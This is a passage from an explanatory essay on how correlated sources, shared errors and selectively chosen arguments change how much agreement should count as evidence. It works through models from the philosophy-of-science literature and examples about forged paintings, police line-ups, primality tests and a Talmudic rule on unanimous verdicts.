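| 10% | One laboratory | 13.6% | 3.6% | 3.8 |
| 10% | Two laboratories | 7.8% | 3.2% | 2.4 |

Two yeses from different laboratories are stronger evidence of forgery than two from the same laboratory when laboratories are reliable half the time, but weaker evidence when they are reliable only a tenth of the time. Using one laboratory twice makes two yeses more likely whether or not the painting is a forgery, so the result depends on which probability grows by the larger factor. In the 50% case, the probability doubles for genuine paintings and grows by less than half for forgeries. In the 10% case, it grows by only a ninth for genuine paintings and by nearly three quarters for forgeries. Dependence among forgeries also made agreement stronger evidence in the example of the forgery workshop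 whose products always showed all three marks.

A laboratory that gives the same answer twice provides evidence that it isn't answering at random. Suppose the colleague starts with even odds that the painting is a forgery and a 10% chance that any given laboratory is reliable. After two yeses from one laboratory, there is a 58% chance that it is reliable. After one yes from each of two laboratories, there is only a 42% chance that at least one of them is reliable. When trust is this low, the colleague gains more by finding out whether one laboratory is reliable than by consulting a second, equally doubtful one.

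In general, separate sources are better exactly when

(1 − a)(1 − r) < 0.5

They are therefore always better if sources are at least 50% likely to be reliable, or if unreliable sources say yes at least half the time. The exceptions make up about 15% of the possible combinations of r and a. This is not the probability of meeting an exception, because nothing suggests that all combinations are equally common. Bovens and Hartmann also prove that a further yes from the same source always adds some support.

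This last result is hard to believe when there are many reports. With r at 0.1 and a at 0.2, ten yeses from one laboratory have a likelihood ratio of over a million, while one yes from each of ten laboratories gives only 83. Someone who had thought the laboratory 90% likely to be useless would end up almost certain of its verdict because it kept giving the same answer.

### Faults that repeat themselves

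Claveau thinks the trouble comes from treating unreliable sources as random. An economist who wants to know whether long-lasting unemployment benefits cause unemployment might compute the correlation between the two across several countries. The result would mislead if some third factor drove both. Repeating the calculation on the same data would give the same number, and nobody would take this as evidence against a third factor. But Bovens and Hartmann's model treats a misleading calculation as if it could easily have given a different result the second time.

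In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Most physicists suspected an unknown fault in the set-up, perhaps in the synchronization of its clocks. Claveau argues that if the team had rerun exactly the same experiment and got the same result, physicists would not have changed their minds, because the fault would still have been there.

Claveau therefore changes one assumption. An unreliable source is now biased: with probability a it always says yes, and otherwise it always says no. Researchers who analyse their data until they get the answer they want would be such a source, as would an animal whose reaction to a drug differs from ours. For two separate sources the likelihood ratio is the same as before. For one source it becomes

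(r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)

however many times the source says yes, since a biased source can't contradict itself. With r at 0.1 and a at 0.2, two yeses from one laboratory now have a ratio of 1.6, against 2.4 from two laboratories. With r at 0.5, the ratios are 6 and 36. Separate sources always win, and the exceptions found by Bovens and Hartmann disappear.

Claveau's description seems to fit most scientific instruments better, though not all. A detector with a loose connection may well give random readings, and repeating the measurement is a sensible way to check for this. Claveau also leaves out miscalibrated instruments. Anyone who knows that a clock is always two minutes slow can correct for the error.

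Ordinary people may instead assume that unreliable sources lie. Landes and Osimani (2020), in *On the Assessed Strength of Agents' Bias*, cite experiments by Peter Collins and colleagues in which participants tended to favour a model of this kind. If an unreliable source always says the opposite of the truth, two yeses from one source have a ratio of r/(1 − r), and two from separate sources have the square of that. Separate sources then give more support if r is above 0.5. Below 0.5, a yes is evidence against the conclusion, and two yeses from separate sources are stronger evidence against it than two from one source.

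### Sources that are partly independent

So far, two reports have shared either everything or nothing, but real sources usually share only some things. A second experiment, ICARUS, checked the OPERA result using the same neutrino beam from CERN but a different detector. A fault in OPERA's detector could not affect ICARUS, but a fault in the beam could have affected both results.

Claveau introduces a number d to cover such cases, which is 0 for a single source and 1 for fully separate sources. The probability that both sources are reliable is r^(1+d), which falls from r to r² as d rises. The probabilities that both are biased towards yes, and that both are biased towards no, follow the same pattern. Claveau sets the remaining probabilities so that each source taken alone is as likely to be reliable as before.

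With this measure, there are exceptions again. Full separation still gives more support than full sharing, but a small step towards independence can reduce support. All the exceptions occur when sources have less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Claveau suggests that one could read this as a warning about very weak sources and keep the thesis for sources that people have some reason to trust.

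Landes found that the measure sometimes produces negative probabilities, which no coherent set of beliefs can include. For example, when r is 0.025, a is 0.9 and d is 0.2, the probability that one source is reliable while the other is biased towards yes comes out at about −0.03%.

Landes acknowledges that some of Claveau's exceptions involve no negative probabilities. With r at 0.05 and a at 0.8, the likelihood ratio starts at 1.066 for a single source, dips to 1.051 when d is 0.3, and reaches 1.136 for separate sources. But the low point requires believing that, if the first source is reliable, the second is almost three times as likely to be biased towards no as towards yes, even though unreliable sources in general are four times as likely to be biased towards yes as towards no. It is hard to think why two laboratories would be related like that.

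Landes proposes a simpler measure, a weighted average of the two extremes. If sources are 30% independent, each probability is 30% of its value for separate sources plus 70% of its value for a single source. This amounts to a 30% chance that the sources share nothing and a 70% chance that they share everything. Averages of probabilities can't be negative, and Claveau's exceptions no longer arise. With r at 0.1 and a at 0.2, the ratio rises from 1.56 for a single source to 1.69 for sources that are 50% independent and 2.42 for separate sources.

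The reason is simple. As independence increases, the probability of two yeses changes along a straight line if the conclusion is true, and along another if it is false. The ratio of the two can then only keep rising or keep falling, so partial independence never adds an exception that was missing at the extremes. (Nor does it remove one that was there, so Bovens and Hartmann's exceptions survive if unreliable sources are random.)

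Landes has the stronger case, at least for two reports whose dependence looks like such an average. Landes has not proved the result for more than two reports, and neither measure covers every way sources can be partly dependent.

### Testing something different

Evidence can also vary in what it is about. The colleague could have the pigment tested again, or have the canvas tested for synthetic fibres. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier keep the assumption that unreliable sources are biased, but also allow that a hypothesis may be only loosely connected to what one can test. They find that the thesis can then fail even when sources are probably reliable.

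One of their numerical examples fits the painting well. Suppose that 33% of forgeries contain modern pigment, because most forgers are careful, and that 1% of genuine paintings do, perhaps because of repairs. The same figures hold for synthetic fibres, and the two marks are conditionally independent. A laboratory has a 75% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one has a 33% chance of being biased towards yes. The colleague starts at 50%, and a single report of modern pigment raises the probability of forgery to 79%. After a second yes, the probability depends on what was tested and by whom:

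| | Two tests of the pigment | One test of the pigment, one of the canvas |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 79% | 67% |
| Two laboratories | 94% | 93% |

If one laboratory does both tests, a yes about the canvas lowers the probability from 79% to 67%, because the colleague starts to suspect that the laboratory would say yes to anything. Only about 11% of forgeries have both marks, so even if the painting is a forgery, the chance that a reliable laboratory finds both is about 8%. That is also the chance that the laboratory is biased towards yes. The colleague would learn nothing new from a second pigment test, so the probability would stay at 79%.

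With two laboratories, the difference between the columns almost disappears, though testing the pigment twice still confirms slightly more. A yes from the second laboratory removes much of the doubt about the first one's report, and modern pigment is nearly conclusive if it is there. In this example, changing the laboratory matters far more than changing the test.

Landes's objection doesn't apply to these results, because all four cases are extremes and none uses Claveau's measure of partial independence. (Claveau and Grenier do use it later in the paper, where they report many further exceptions.) When one source makes both reports, there are exceptions for every value of r and a, provided that the tested marks are rare enough among genuine paintings and not too common among forgeries. This rules out Claveau's earlier suggestion that weak sources are to blame.

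Let p be the probability of a mark if the conclusion is true and q its probability if the conclusion is false. Testing two different marks can do worse than testing one mark twice only if p + q is less than 1, which means the mark is more likely to be absent when the conclusion is false than present when it is true. This is common. Claveau and Grenier cite a review of medical screening tests in which more tests had this profile than the opposite one.

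### Honest mistakes and partial bias

In all these models, a reliable source never makes a mistake, and an unreliable source's reports are unrelated to the truth unless it is a liar. Neither assumption fits drug trials. A well-run trial can miss a real effect or find a false one by chance, while a trial whose sponsor wants a positive result may still report a negative one if the drug does nothing.

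Osimani and Landes (2023) model such cases in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*. Reliable sources make random errors. Biased sources support the conclusion more often than reliable ones do, whether or not it is true, but they don't always support it.

Suppose a reliable team finds an effect in 80% of trials of drugs that work and 5% of trials of drugs that don't, so a positive result from it has a likelihood ratio of 16. A biased team reports an effect in 95% of trials of drugs that work and 80% of trials of drugs that don't, so its positive results have a ratio of only 1.2. If half of all teams are biased, two positive results from one team have a combined ratio of 2.4, and one positive result from each of two teams gives a combined ratio of 4.2, so the more varied evidence confirms more in this case.

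The model also gives sensible results for long runs of agreement. Even if the drug works, a reliable team has only an 11% chance of getting ten favourable results out of ten, while a biased team has a 60% chance. Ten out of ten from one team therefore suggests bias. Its likelihood ratio is 6.6, compared with more than a million for ten yeses from one laboratory in the earlier example. Ten teams with one favourable trial each would have a ratio of nearly 1,400.

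The thesis has exceptions in this model too, but for a different reason. Two yeses from one source confirm more than one yes from each of two sources exactly when a yes from a biased source has a higher likelihood ratio than a yes from a reliable one. This can happen because the model calls a source biased only because it says yes more often. Suppose the biased team reports an effect in 99% of trials of drugs that work and 5.5% of trials of drugs that don't. Its yes then has a ratio of 18, compared with 16 for the reliable team. Two yeses from one team suggest that it is the biased kind, which in this case raises confidence in the conclusion. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, contrast this with Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which one source can confirm more because its repeated yeses suggest that it is reliable.

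In this example, repetition confirms only slightly more, with a ratio of 293 for one team against 291 for two. The gap is larger if reliable teams often miss real effects. If they detect only 10% of them, and biased teams report an effect in 6% of trials of useless drugs, the ratios are 162 for one team and 98 for two.

Osimani and Landes conclude that the thesis holds in most realistic cases, since biased sources are usually very biased. This is plausible for sponsored research, where the worry is that a favourable result means little. It is less clear in fields where careful studies are too small to detect most real effects, because a source that reports effects more often might just be better at detecting them.

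### Deciding where to look next

Claveau and Grenier call the thesis a rule of thumb with exceptions. Even on their least favourable reading, variety increases support in about three quarters of the possible combinations of values. Since nobody knows how often each combination occurs in practice, this is only weak evidence about how often the rule works. A better reason to trust the rule is that the faults people most often worry about, such as a contaminated sample, a mistaken assumption or a sponsor's interest, tend to recur when the same source repeats the work.

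Someone with a particular doubt can do better than follow the rule. If the colleague suspects that the laboratory's machine gives random readings, repeating the test is a good check. If the colleague suspects a fixed fault, a second laboratory without that fault is better. And if the evidence so far rests on one striking but doubtful finding, having someone else confirm that finding may be more useful than looking for another mark that most forgeries lack.

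The colleague could also test the laboratory by sending it a sample from a painting known to be genuine. In Claveau's model, a correct "no" would rule out a bias towards "yes", so the laboratory's "yes" about the suspect painting would be conclusive. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable laboratory would often give the correct "no" by luck, so with r at 0.5 and a at 0.2, that answer would raise the likelihood ratio of a "yes" about the suspect painting only from 6 to 7.25.

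## How a shared error weakens agreement and can reverse it

So far we have mostly compared two reports. With thirty, nobody can trace every fault that each pair might share, so people often settle for an overall discount. One such discount is the effective number, the number of independent sources that would provide as much evidence as a given set of correlated ones.

Suppose thirty appraisers each estimate the year in which an artist painted a picture, and each is typically off by 20 years. If their errors are independent, the average of the thirty estimates is typically off by 20/√30, or 3.7 years, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.2. This happens if a fifth of the variance (the average squared error) comes from something the appraisers share, such as a misdated reference book, and the rest is each appraiser's own. The individual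 errors still cancel, but the shared error remains however many appraisers there are. The average is now typically off by 9.5 years, about the same as the average of four or five independent estimates.

In general, N sources whose errors all have correlation ρ with one another are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent sources. As N grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

| Correlation | 3 sources | 10 sources | 30 sources | Ceiling |
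|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

The survey statistician Leslie Kish published the formula in 1965 for surveys that interview several people from the same household or neighbourhood. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for sources such as experts and described the resulting ceilings as "remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used Kish's formula to estimate that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes.

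The same discount can apply to likelihood ratios. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) assumes that the experts are equally good and equally correlated, and that their errors follow a bell curve. If they all report the same ratio, the combined ratio is that ratio raised to the power of the effective number of experts. For thirty experts who each report a ratio of 3, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the combined ratio is 3 to the power of 4.4, or about 127, compared with over 200 trillion if their errors were uncorrelated.

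This also helps explain when a group should be more confident than any of its members. Suppose we start from even odds, and one well-calibrated expert puts the probability of forgery at 70% while another puts it at 80%. If their errors are independent, Kahn's model gives 90%, because each expert has evidence that the other lacks. If the correlation is 0.95, it gives 76%, close to their average, because the experts are mostly reporting the same evidence.

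It's easy to measure ρ wrongly, because good sources tend to agree even when their mistakes are independent. If half of a set of paintings are forgeries, and two experts with independent mistakes are each right 90% of the time, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.64. Putting 0.64 into the formula would count thirty such experts as 1.5 independent experts instead of 30. The correlation has to be measured separately among forgeries and among genuine paintings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes two AI models that looked much more correlated than the others until the calculation separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

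A more basic limitation is that the effective number never goes down when another source agrees, so it can't represent cases where more agreement should make us less confident.

### When more agreement lowers confidence

Suppose several experts examine the suspect painting separately. Left to themselves, each calls it a forgery with probability 0.9 if it is one and 0.3 if it is genuine. But there is a 30% chance, whether or not the painting is a forgery, that a rival of the seller has sent all of them a convincing false story about where it came from. In that case, every one of them will call it a forgery. If n experts all do so, the combined likelihood ratio is

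(0.7 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.3)

The last column of the table starts from even odds of forgery.

| Experts, all saying "forgery" | Chance of this if forged | Chance of this if genuine | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the rival wrote to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 51% | 1.8 | 42% |
| 3 | 81% | 32% | 2.5 | 53% |
| 5 | 71% | 30% | 2.4 | 59% |
| 10 | 54% | 30% | 1.8 | 71% |
| 20 | 39% | 30% | 1.3 | 88% |

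Agreement among ten experts is therefore no stronger evidence than the opinion of one, and agreement among twenty is weaker. Without the possibility of a letter, the ratio for ten would have been 59,049.

The first few experts help because they make an honest mistake less likely. By the third, there is only a 2% chance that the experts judged for themselves and all wrongly condemned a genuine painting. Further agreement can barely reduce that chance, and its main effect is to make it more likely that the experts had read the letter. Experts who judge for themselves miss one forgery in ten, so ten of them would all recognize a forgery only 35% of the time, and twenty only 12%, while experts who have read the letter always agree. If they had read it, their verdicts provide no evidence about the painting.

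In this example the ratio falls towards 1 but never below it, because the rival is equally likely to write whether the picture is forged or genuine. If the rival wrote about 40% of genuine pictures and 20% of forgeries, agreement among twenty experts would give a ratio of 0.74, and the colleague should then think forgery less likely than before anyone had looked.

The ratio falls because honest experts sometimes miss a forgery. If they never did, a real forgery would always produce perfect agreement, so perfect agreement wouldn't suggest a letter. The ratio would then rise and level off at 1/0.3, or about 3.3. With a 30% chance of a letter, no number of agreeing experts could raise it further, however good they were. More generally, if there is a probability s that a shared error would make all the arguments agree even though the conclusion is false, the likelihood ratio of their agreement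 can't exceed 1/s. A 1% chance of such an error limits the ratio to 100.

Kish's discount would not have accounted for most of this. The correlation between the experts' verdicts is 0.41 among genuine paintings but only 0.03 among forgeries, so no single ρ describes both groups. Even with ρ = 0.41, the discount would give a ratio of 3.6 for ten agreeing experts, twice the correct value.

If one of the ten experts disagreed, the ratio for forgery would be about 2,800, compared with 1.8 if all ten agreed, because a single dissent proves that there was no letter. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the letter convinces everyone who reads it. If each expert who reads it still has a 5% chance of calling the painting genuine, the ratio drops to 3.9 for nine votes out of ten and rises to 2.4 for ten out of ten. Nine votes are then still stronger evidence of forgery than ten, but the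 dissent no longer comes close to proving that there was no letter.

Finding out whether the rival wrote is more useful than asking an eleventh expert. If the colleague learns that there was no letter, the ratio for ten agreeing experts rises from 1.8 to 59,049. Without that information, an eleventh agreeing expert would lower the ratio from 1.8 to 1.7.

### Pots, line-ups and prime numbers

The best-known paper on this effect, *Too good to be true* by Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), begins with an imaginary Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. However, 1% of pots, half of them British, come from workshops that added a lot of the element to their clay. The test is positive for these pots 90% of the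 time, wherever they were made.

Five positive tests in a row raise the probability that the pot is British to 95%. Further positive tests lower it to 90% after ten, 62% after twenty, and eventually 50%. If 80% of the adulterated pots were British, the probability would end up at 80% instead. If the test still worked a little on adulterated pots, the probability would fall for a while and then climb towards certainty, because enough results from even a poor test will settle the question.

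Gunn and colleagues then apply the model to police line-ups. They take their error rates from an experiment with staged crimes that Foster and colleagues published in 1994. When the culprit was in the line-up, 48% of witnesses failed to pick him. When he was absent, 80% picked somebody anyway, so if they chose at random among six people, an innocent suspect had a 13% chance of being picked. Gunn and colleagues also assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that 90% of witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty.

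If the chance of guilt starts at 50%, three agreeing witnesses raise it to a peak of 94%. More agreeing witnesses then lower it, and with ten it is only 59%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also called *Too good to be true*, found the line-up result hard to believe. He suspected that it relied heavily on an assumption of independence, and pointed out that the paper contained no data on actual police line-ups. He thought the mathematics was interesting and somewhat relevant to real problems, but how readily people applied it to particular real cases disturbed him.

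The model is wrong to treat witnesses at a fair line-up as independent, because witnesses to a crime in daylight all get a better view than witnesses to one in the dark. Suppose that 84% of witnesses recognize the culprit in the half of cases where the view was good, and only 20% do in the other half. The average is still 52%, as in the experiment. But ten honest witnesses will now all pick a guilty suspect about 9% of the time, instead of 0.1%, so their agreement is much less suspicious. The probability of guilt after ten unanimous witnesses is then 96%, instead of 59%. It still peaks at four witnesses, but falls by only about one percentage point between four and ten.

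A reader of Gelman's post noted that witnesses may all pick the same person because of one striking feature, such as blond hair, even when the line-up is run properly. If that is common, the 1% figure for bias is too low, and even three agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence than the model implies. Gunn and colleagues think their rates are probably optimistic, and say that if the model included slight biases as well as extreme ones, the result would depend heavily on how common each kind was. I would therefore trust the general warning and ignore the percentages.

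The last example is much more solid because engineers have measured the failure rate. Encryption software needs large prime numbers, and it often checks them with the Rabin–Miller test. A prime always passes, while a composite (non-prime) number passes each round with a probability of at most 1/4, so the probability that it passes all 64 rounds is at most 4⁻⁶⁴, or 2⁻¹²⁸.

That calculation leaves out errors in the computer's memory, which sometimes flip a single bit from 0 to 1 or the reverse. Using data that Google collected on its machines, Gunn and colleagues estimate that a given bit has about a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of flipping each second. They also show that one flipped bit can make a simple prime-checking program accept every odd number. Over a month in memory, that bit has about a 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ chance of flipping, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the advertised error rate. After 21 rounds, a memory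 fault is already a more likely cause of a false pass than bad luck in the test, so the remaining 43 rounds add almost nothing.

Confidence here levels off rather than falling, because a prime never fails the test. More rounds can't raise it much, but error-correcting memory can, because it addresses the fault that the rounds share.

### A court that acquits when all the judges convict

Gunn and colleagues also cite a rule from the Babylonian Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate. If every judge of a Sanhedrin (a Jewish high court) votes to convict in a capital case, the court acquits the defendant. In their account, the ancient judges took the lack of dissent as a sign that some evidence in the defendant's favour was still undiscovered.

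The passage itself (*Sanhedrin* 17a) gives a different reason. In the translation in Sefaria's *Unanimous Juries in Louisiana*, Rav Kahana states the rule, and the Talmud explains it by a tradition that the court must wait overnight before convicting, in case a judge thinks of a reason to acquit. Judges who have all voted to convict will no longer find one. The rule therefore rests on the defendant's loss of a procedural protection, not on an inference that he is likely to be innocent or that the evidence is unreliable.

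Not all commentators agree that a defendant whom every judge votes to convict goes free. *The Unanimous Verdict According to the Talmud* (Glatt, 2013) describes how the medieval scholar Meir Abulafia read the Aramaic word for "acquit" in its other sense, "send away". On that reading, the court sends the defendant to his death at once, since a unanimous vote leaves no reason to wait. That would be the opposite of the rule Gunn and colleagues need. But it is a minority view, and Feldman notes that Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, accepted the plain meaning that the defendant goes free. Commentators also disagree about whether the rule covers the ordinary capital courts of 23 judges or only the Great Sanhedrin of 71.

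The idea that unanimity is suspicious does appear in later commentary. Zvi Hirsch Chajes, a nineteenth-century scholar, argued that a Sanhedrin judge had to be clever enough to defend even an impossible position. If none of the judges found anything to say for the accused, he thought, they were not doing their job and one should suspect collusion. Glatt finds a similar fear of collusion in the sixteenth-century scholar Judah Loew.

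Gunn and colleagues calculate how the probability of guilt changes with the number of votes to convict in a court of 23 judges. They take error rates from research on juries, so each judge votes to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones. They assume that in a biased trial each judge votes to convict 95% of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty. If 1% of trials are biased and half of all defendants are guilty, the probability of guilt is more than 99.9% with 18 votes to convict, 79% with 22, and 59% with all 23. They acknowledge that the probabilities in real courts would differ, partly because judges talk to one another.

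In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan suggests more specifically that the shared error might come from coercion. A ruler who wants somebody dead can force a court to convict, and a court under orders tends to be unanimous, so one dissent is a sign that the judges were free to decide. Dewan adds that forcing a unanimous verdict is pointless if the court has committed to acquitting whenever the judges are unanimous.

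A ruler could get around the rule by ordering one judge to dissent. Dewan argues that a convincing dissent is hard to fake when judges must give recorded reasons. That may hold for a while, but a ruler who knows the rule has a strong incentive to make the effort. Dewan also accepts that the rule doesn't help against a ruler who packs the court with a loyal majority and lets the others object. So there are decent arguments for such a rule, but they are modern reconstructions, and the Talmud's own explanation is about the overnight delay.

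### Many weak arguments

People who have to decide something without clear-cut evidence face the same problem, usually without any figures for the chance of a shared error. Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training, used to look for one fairly strong argument on such questions, but the resulting opinions kept changing as new evidence came in. Other people's opinions held up better. Sinick came to think this was because they relied on many weak, largely independent arguments, and recommended doing the same.

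Sinick's main example was the claim that, on average, studying a quantitative subject at university raises later earnings. Sinick gave six arguments for it. Graduates in these subjects earn more, many well-paid jobs in finance and software need the skills, and the degree signals intelligence to employers. The subjects also give students clearer feedback about whether they are right. Conventional wisdom supports the claim, and Sinick's contrarian friends had never disputed it.

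Each argument has a reasonable counterargument. For instance, the graduates may earn more only because they were more able to begin with. If each counterargument independently had a 50% chance of succeeding, all six would succeed only 1.6% of the time. Sinick recognized that the counterarguments weren't fully independent, and ended up about 90% confident.

I think 90% is still rather high, partly because an argument that survives its counterargument is still only a weak argument. The arguments may also share a mistake. Sinick admits that the conventional wisdom probably comes from people noticing that these graduates earn more. The friends' silence may well come from the same observation, so if ability explains the difference in earnings, three of the arguments fail together. If there were a 20% chance that a single mistake made all six fail, the chance that they all failed would be 21%,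 not 1.6%.

In later discussion, Sinick suggested that the assumption of independence was probably the biggest problem with relying on many weak arguments. Sinick thought that when sophisticated people go wrong by relying on such arguments, it is usually because one thing is driving all of them. Sinick gave the example of an investor considering a start-up. The sector is growing, the investor's colleagues like the project, it looks good on its merits, and impressive people are joining the field. But a bubble could produce all four signs by attracting money and talented people and by influencing how the investor and the colleagues judge the project.

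Suppose there is a 30% chance of a bubble, and otherwise each sign is as reliable as one of the art experts left to themselves. The four signs then have a combined ratio of about 2.5, where an investor who treated them as independent would calculate 81. (An investor who had looked only for good signs would have a similar problem even without a bubble.)

Sinick still thought that weak arguments were worth collecting, preferably alongside an attempt to find a strong one. One suggestion was to ask what the world would look like if the claim were true, make between four and eight independent predictions, and check them. This is better than listing reasons because a prediction can fail. But if a bubble would make all the predictions come true, the start-up could pass every check and still be a bad investment. The investor therefore needs at least one check that a bubble wouldn't affect, such as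 whether customers keep paying when the company charges enough to cover its costs. Four more good signs of the kind that a bubble produces would lower the ratio from 2.5 to 2.0, while one equally reliable sign that a bubble couldn't influence would raise it from 2.5 to about 7.5.

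## Arguments collected after the conclusion was chosen

An investor who ignores the bad signs about a start-up can end up with four good ones even when there is no bubble. This is selective search, which means looking for, or reporting, only the arguments that favour a conclusion already chosen. Each sign may be accurate, and the signs may even be conditionally independent, but they will still mislead anyone who doesn't know how the investor picked them.

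Suppose an art dealer could check 20 features of a painting for signs of forgery. Each feature independently looks suspicious with probability 0.5 if the painting is a forgery and 0.3 if it is genuine. The likelihood ratio for forgery is then 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, for a suspicious feature and 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, for an innocent-looking one.

The dealer goes through the features until three look suspicious, then stops and reports those three. Since 96.5% of genuine paintings and nearly all forgeries have at least three suspicious features, the dealer would almost always find three, whether or not the painting was forged. The dealer's report therefore has a ratio of only 1.04, and a colleague who starts at even odds should raise their confidence in forgery from 50% to 51%. A colleague who ignored how the dealer chose the features would calculate a combined ratio of 4.6 and raise their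 confidence to 82%.

If the dealer instead checks all 20 features and reports every suspicious one, the colleague also learns that the rest looked innocent. Genuine paintings have six suspicious features on average and forgeries have ten, so a report of seven lowers the odds of forgery to 0.45 times what they were, and a report of ten raises them to 5.7 times.

| Suspicious features reported | Ratio at face value | Ratio if the dealer stopped at that number | Ratio if these are all there were among the 20 |
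|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 1.04 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 12.9 | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 35.7 | 2.4 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 165 | 12 | 5.7 |

The ratio also depends on how many features the dealer checked before stopping. If the first three were all suspicious, the ratio really is 4.6. If the third suspicious feature was the seventh one checked, the ratio is 1.2. If it was the eighth, the ratio is 0.86, and the same three complaints count slightly against forgery.

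### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, describes an extreme case of selective search in *The Bottom Line*. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one of them contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, hint at which one. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a clever arguer. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A. A curious inquirer would first list the signs for both boxes, then work out the probability that B contains the diamond.

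Different signs would have changed the inquirer's probability but not the arguer's conclusion, so buyers can learn from that conclusion only which owner paid more. Yudkowsky means this mainly as a warning about one's own thinking. A driver with squealing brakes can look for reasons why the car doesn't need fixing, but the driver's safety depends on the rule that actually produced the conclusion, in this case "Never repair anything expensive."

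Yudkowsky adds that whatever the arguer writes above the conclusion will not change how often such conclusions are right. This is true on average, but a buyer who reads the whole sheet can still learn something, because a good case is usually harder to make for an empty box. A dealer determined to find ten suspicious features would find them in 59% of forgeries but fewer than 5% of genuine paintings.

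In a sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky considers a buyer who can't inspect the boxes and must rely on an arguer who never lies but leaves things out. He simplifies this to a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with each bias equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability of a bias towards heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results, the probability is 89%. If the speaker would have named three heads whenever there were at least three, it is 59%. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and it is 6%.

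The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, works the same way. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens another door to reveal an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room however the host chose that door, but the chance of winning by switching to the remaining door depends on how the host chose. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant did not pick, switching wins two thirds of the time. If the host always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, and it happens to be empty, switching makes no difference. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the prize, switching always loses.

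In the forum discussion of *What evidence filtered evidence*, Yudkowsky explained that a listener's confidence during a one-sided argument should rise with each point, because each one shows that the arguer hadn't yet run out, and then drop sharply when the arguer does run out. Suppose the dealer reports every suspicious feature, one at a time. After seven complaints, the colleague should be 71% confident of forgery if the dealer may have more. If the dealer then has nothing to add, this should fall to 31%. If lightning strikes the dealer after the seventh complaint, the colleague should stay at 71%, because the interruption gives no information about how many complaints were left.

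### Opera and human welfare

Selective search can also happen when someone's reasons for a conclusion change but the conclusion doesn't. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis (2016) imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver says that the opera is the best cause for that too.

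Lewis points out that the best option for one purpose is rarely the best for another, even when options that are good for one tend to be good for the other. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but the best runners are not the best throwers, partly because top athletes have to specialize. Although a fast serve helps in tennis, the fastest server is unlikely to be the best player, because many others serve nearly as fast and, by chance, one of them is likely to be better at the rest of the game. It is less surprising for one option to be best for both purposes when there are few options, when the purposes are closely related, or when a few options are far better than the rest.

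Suppose there are 1,000 causes, and being the best for the arts raises a cause's chance of also being the best for human welfare from 0.1% to 1%. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that Oliver is biased and would praise the opera regardless, and that otherwise he would praise it only if it really were the best for welfare. His claim then has a likelihood ratio of about 2. It raises the probability that the opera is best for welfare from 1% to 2%, and the probability that he is biased from 50% to 99%.

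The essay's real targets are people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some members who supported charities for the global poor or for animals later came to believe that the far future matters overwhelmingly. Many of them then concluded that their old charities were also the best for the far future. Lewis finds it suspicious that they tend to stop arguing once they reach this conclusion. They call direct work on the far future speculative, but do not show that the long-run effects of their own charities are any less speculative. Lewis admits that he has made similar arguments for global poverty charities.

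Some readers thought people put too much weight on the essay, because many good causes do have several benefits. Work against climate change, for instance, often reduces air pollution too. Others replied that shared benefits don't make one option the best for both causes. Taking sulphur out of diesel improves air quality a lot but does very little for the climate. A campaigner for meat substitutes who cared most about animal suffering would probably start with chicken, while one who cared most about emissions would probably start with beef. This reply seems right, and it fits Lewis's own view that a good option for one cause will often be pretty good for another.

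A better objection is that some goals are very hard to measure. If nobody can estimate what helps the far future, a charity with well-proven benefits today might be as good a guess as any. Lewis accepts that an indirect measure can sometimes beat a poor direct estimate, but the charity's supporters would still need to explain why it is the best indirect measure. Another reply is that organizers of public debates often ask people to defend the cause they work on. Someone who argues that fighting poverty is best for the far future may be doing so because a host asked them to.

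### Biased people with good arguments

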